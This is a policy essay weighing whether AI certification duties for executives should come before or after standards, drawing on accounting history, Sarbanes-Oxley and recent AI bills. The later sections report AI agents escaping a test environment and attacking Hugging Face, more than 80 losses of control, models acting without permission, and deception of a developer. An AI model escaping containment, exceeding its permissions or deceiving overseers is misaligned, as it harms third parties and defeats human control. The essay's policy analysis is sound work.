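In accounting, the duty to certify usually came before the standards, and Illinois has chosen the same order for AI audits. Personal certification by a chief executive is a harder case, because an executive who signs a false certificate could go to prison.

### The case for standards first

Anyone who signs a statement under threat of prison should be able to find out beforehand what would make it false. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Suppose a chief executive must certify that her company's monitoring of dangerous requests is "effective", and she signs after her staff tell her that it catches 90 per cent of them. After an attack, a jury decides that effective monitoring would have caught 99 per cent, though no standard gave that figure when she signed.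 *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) argues that without standards, companies lack guidance on what satisfies the law and outside certifiers lack objective criteria.

Signers face less legal risk than it seems if the law punishes only statements they know to be false. During the fight over SB 1047, the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replies that an honest mistake is not perjury. Perjury is rarely charged, and convictions are even rarer, because intent is hard to prove. The executive in the example did not lie, because she thought 90 per cent was good enough. A more cynical executive who thought 50 per cent was good enough would not have lied either. Until "effective" has an agreed meaning, hardly any signers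 risk punishment, and the public learns very little from the certificate.

Vague duties also encourage defensive paperwork. A signer who doesn't know which records will protect her has a reason to demand all of them. In 2004 auditors tested too many controls because they could not predict what inspectors would want. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could likewise turn into a "checkbox exercise". Large companies could bear the cost more easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

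Lawmakers who act early may also write a poor method into law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed to serious risks. In the journal version of their paper on audit boards, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) think an audit standard that suited ChatGPT on its release in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and then changed how people could use it.

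### The case for duty first

People want a standard more when they are liable. An executive who may have to defend her signature in court would like a written standard to cite, and so would her insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects liability insurers to want AI standards that are auditable, detailed and current enough to help them price a policy. In 2024, Anthropic first asked California to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" in SB 1047 with a system that deterred companies by holding them responsible for harm. After the bill was amended, Anthropic (2024) wrote that courts would consider a company's safety protocol when assessing its liability, and that this gave companies "real incentives" to think about foreseeable risks.

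*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from other industries that regulation can come before a mature safety science. Aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power all lacked one when regulation began, and regulators relied on the pressure of their requirements to produce it. The comparison is partly fair, but aviation regulators could inspect an aircraft and refuse to let it fly, so they did not have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

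Waiting for consensus can also give the regulated companies a veto, because many of the experts who would have to agree work for them. The think tank CSIS found some support for this worry in American state bills up to June 2026. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most demanding bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law. This is not proof of a veto, because lawmakers may have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, three former officials and policy experts accept that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" but argue that open questions about a regulator's design are no reason to delay it.

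Companies can face lawsuits even where no standards exist. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the damage their models cause, however careful they were, so a court would not need a definition of adequate care. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* is sympathetic to the proposal but argues for criminal offences too, because damages transfer money without establishing whether the conduct was wrong. Damages also do little about a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

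The most direct proposal to copy the 2002 law is *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), which calls for personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies today resemble public companies before 2002 because both know more than outsiders, report on themselves, have reasons to exaggerate and don't have to let anyone verify their claims. The last comparison is wrong, because public companies had needed independent audits since the 1930s. The other similarities are good reasons to want certification, but they don't give AI companies anything like the accounting principles that Congress could take for granted.

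### How long did the standards take?

We can test both arguments against accounting history. I count a standard as usable, even if incomplete, once it was public, regulators were willing to rely on it, and a signer and a critic could check the same statement against the same criteria.

| Duty | First usable text | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 1933: executives and accountants become liable for false registration statements | 1939: first bulletins of the Committee on Accounting Procedure | About 6 years |
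| March 1941: auditors must state that they followed GAAS | September 1948: the profession adopts nine standards | 7½ years |
| December 1977: companies must maintain internal accounting controls | September 1992: COSO's framework | 14¾ years |
| August 2002: executives must certify their evaluation of controls | May 2007: SEC guidance for managers and a shorter auditing standard | 4¾ years |

The average lag is a little over eight years, but it depends heavily on what counts as a usable standard. If the PCAOB's long auditing standard of June 2004 counts as usable for managers, the last lag falls to under two years. If a standard is usable only once the SEC presumes that departures from it are misleading, the first lag rises to forty years.

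On any of these definitions, the duty came before the standards and was useful before they existed. The filings of 1935 showed where accounting rules were missing, and most companies in the GAO's survey changed their controls after 1977. Companies twice persuaded the SEC to drop a proposal for a report on controls, in 1980 and after 1988, partly because no criteria existed. If Congress had also waited for criteria in 1977, companies would have had no general duty to maintain controls until 1992. This is good evidence for the veto argument.

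The evidence that liability produces standards is weaker. The 1977 duty carried criminal penalties, which should have created strong demand for a standard, yet that standard took the longest to appear. Congress had given nobody the job of writing one. Standards came much faster when somebody had that job and a regulator was waiting for the result. The first accounting bulletins appeared a year after the SEC offered to defer to the profession, and the PCAOB's first standard on controls took two years. Illinois, like Congress in 1977, has not assigned anyone to write a standard.

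### Why AI may not follow the same path

In accounting, long prison sentences came last. Deliberate lies in a registration statement were already a crime in 1933, punishable by up to five years in prison, but an executive's main risk was a civil suit, which she could defend by showing that she had investigated reasonably. Congress attached criminal penalties to the undefined control duty of 1977 but later narrowed them. The ten- and twenty-year sentences came in 2002 and applied only to the certificate about the accounts, not the one about controls. Accounting is therefore a precedent for early civil liability with a good-faith defence, but a poor one for threatening executives with long prison sentences over undefined terms.

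What auditors examined also changed slowly. An auditor could count the stock in a warehouse in 1948 much as he had in 1941. If AI algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year for 4¾ years, the shortest lag in the table, developers could build a model of the same ability with about one five-thousandth of the computing power. The rate may well fall, but even a much lower one would make a standard for particular tests obsolete before it was finished. Delay would also do more harm than it did in accounting, because developers would release several generations of models in those years without any duty to certify. Rules about keeping records and reporting results would stay useful longer than rules about test scores.

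Accountants also wrote their standards under a regulator, the SEC, which accepted some and rejected or overrode others. AI evaluators have started writing standards too. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, which bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. But no American regulator has the job of deciding whether AEF-1 is good enough. A regulator would also find it hard to check how evaluators apply it because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

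### Three certificates on the same facts

Suppose a company is about to release a model. An outside laboratory has tried 200 times to get the model's help with making a toxin and has succeeded three times. The company promises such laboratories ten working days in its published framework, but it gave this one six. Its internal log lists 14 occasions on which the model acted without permission, and it has reported 11 of them to the regulator. The head of safety emails all this to the chief executive, who reads it and then signs a certificate. She knows the same facts whichever certificate she signs, so any difference between the possible certificates comes from their wording and the standards behind them.

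| Certificate | Evidence that she knew it was false | Standard it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is safe." | The three successes, if they exceed a legal limit | An acceptable failure rate and an agreed test |
| "We followed our published framework." | The promise of ten days, the laboratory's record of six and the email | Minimum contents for frameworks, a fixed edition, and a rule on which departures matter |
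| "We disclosed every test result and incident known to us." | The log of 14 incidents, the report of 11 and the email | Definitions of a result and an incident, and a rule on whose knowledge counts |

The laboratory succeeded in 1.5 per cent of its attempts, and no law establishes whether that is too many. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, although regulators have done so for aircraft. It argues that the public must help choose the rate, because engineers cannot settle it and companies should not certify themselves against a rate they chose themselves.

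One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, tries to define an acceptable level of risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer's safeguards would have to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Outside verifiers would apply this test. It would hardly work for executive certification, because an executive may sincerely believe that faster drug discovery outweighs a small chance of a pandemic, and no document in her files could prove that she believed otherwise.

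The second certificate is much easier to prove false, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed something close to it. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 suggests that developers certify every year that they have complied with their own frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Each developer's framework would have to name the officer mainly responsible for carrying it out. But the company would make the statement, so this is an attestation, and the named officer would not personally answer for it.

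California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows two ways such a certificate could fail. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. Breaching an internal policy would not make a certificate about the published framework false. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If so, the chief executive could have signed the certificate honestly during the attack. An AI certificate would therefore need a clause, like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, on how bad news reaches executives.

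The third certificate doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the model is. A prosecutor only has to compare two lists and show that the executive had seen the longer one. But the wording is too broad, because developers run huge numbers of automated tests and some results would help an attacker if published. A workable version would cover completed tests for a short list of catastrophic risks and let the company send sensitive results only to the regulator.

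"Incident" is hard to define. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every case. Under Anthropic's proposed definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a case without injuries could still count on other grounds, for example if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's definition, according to the summary, just lists "loss of control". An executive might therefore have to report all of the more than 80 cases under the Act's definition, but only a few or none under Anthropic's. California lawmakers faced the same choice in 2025 and limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

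An executive can also keep the third certificate true by not looking for incidents. Companies that had admitted weak controls under Sarbanes-Oxley fared worse in court than those that had not, so executives would have a reason not to look. The law would therefore have to require certain tests as well as honest reports of them. To catch companies that hide results, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and track computing power to find undisclosed models. They would also protect employees who report omissions, and perhaps pay them.

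### How could lawmakers stage the duty?

Lawmakers could start by requiring developers to make factual statements. Under Anthropic's proposal, for example, a developer would attest to compliance and publish its results. Lawmakers could choose light enforcement at first and reconsider as models improve and outside evaluators gain experience. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that disclosures now should give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. The main weakness is that a developer's statements can all be true while its model is dangerous. Lawmakers may also never write the later rules, particularly if the first law doesn't require them to.

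A regulator could name interim criteria instead. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, about a tenth of the shortest lag in the table. That deadline is plausible for a list of required contents, but not for a limit on risk. The bill would impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and reserve criminal penalties for people who wilfully disobey an emergency order about a model. Such an order specifies exactly what the company must stop doing, so it solves the problem of notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants binding federal standards. ARI would have government examiners check compliance first, and bring in accredited private verifiers only when the market for verification is strong enough to resist capture by the companies. Both plans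 depend on the government hiring people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the developers.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that some senators discussed a looser criterion, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty could start at once because courts, as Brookings notes, have centuries of experience with reasonable care. But they have little experience applying it to frontier models, and an executive might learn what was reasonable only after a disaster.

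When a duty to certify begins matters as much as its criteria. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers at first volunteer their models to a new standards body for up to 30 days before release. Passing the body's tests would become compulsory in the American market once the tests had proved "effective and robust". This protects companies from a bad test, but it also gives them a reason to keep finding faults in the tests to delay the requirement, and they would provide most of the body's money. The three writers for the Council on Foreign Relations would therefore let only neutral funders pay for defining "safe", and would spend the industry's money on shared testing equipment.

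A fixed date removes that temptation. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, although it concedes that no mature group of evaluators exists. The EU also chose fixed dates when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. But the standards may not be ready by the fixed date, and lawmakers would then have to either enforce a vague duty or postpone it.

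Penalties could rise once a regulator has recognised a standard. The EU similarly gave developers of general-purpose models a year without fines, though that year ended on a fixed date rather than when a standard was recognised. Anthropic has also suggested that lawmakers start lightly and revisit enforcement later. With a personal certificate, a false statement could bring civil penalties from the first day, but prison only if the signer knew it was false and it concerned something a recognised standard defines. Companies would then have a reason to delay recognition, since it would expose their executives to prison. Lawmakers could counter this by letting the regulator write the standard itself if nobody had produced an acceptable one by a set date, much as the SEC threatened to do in 1937.
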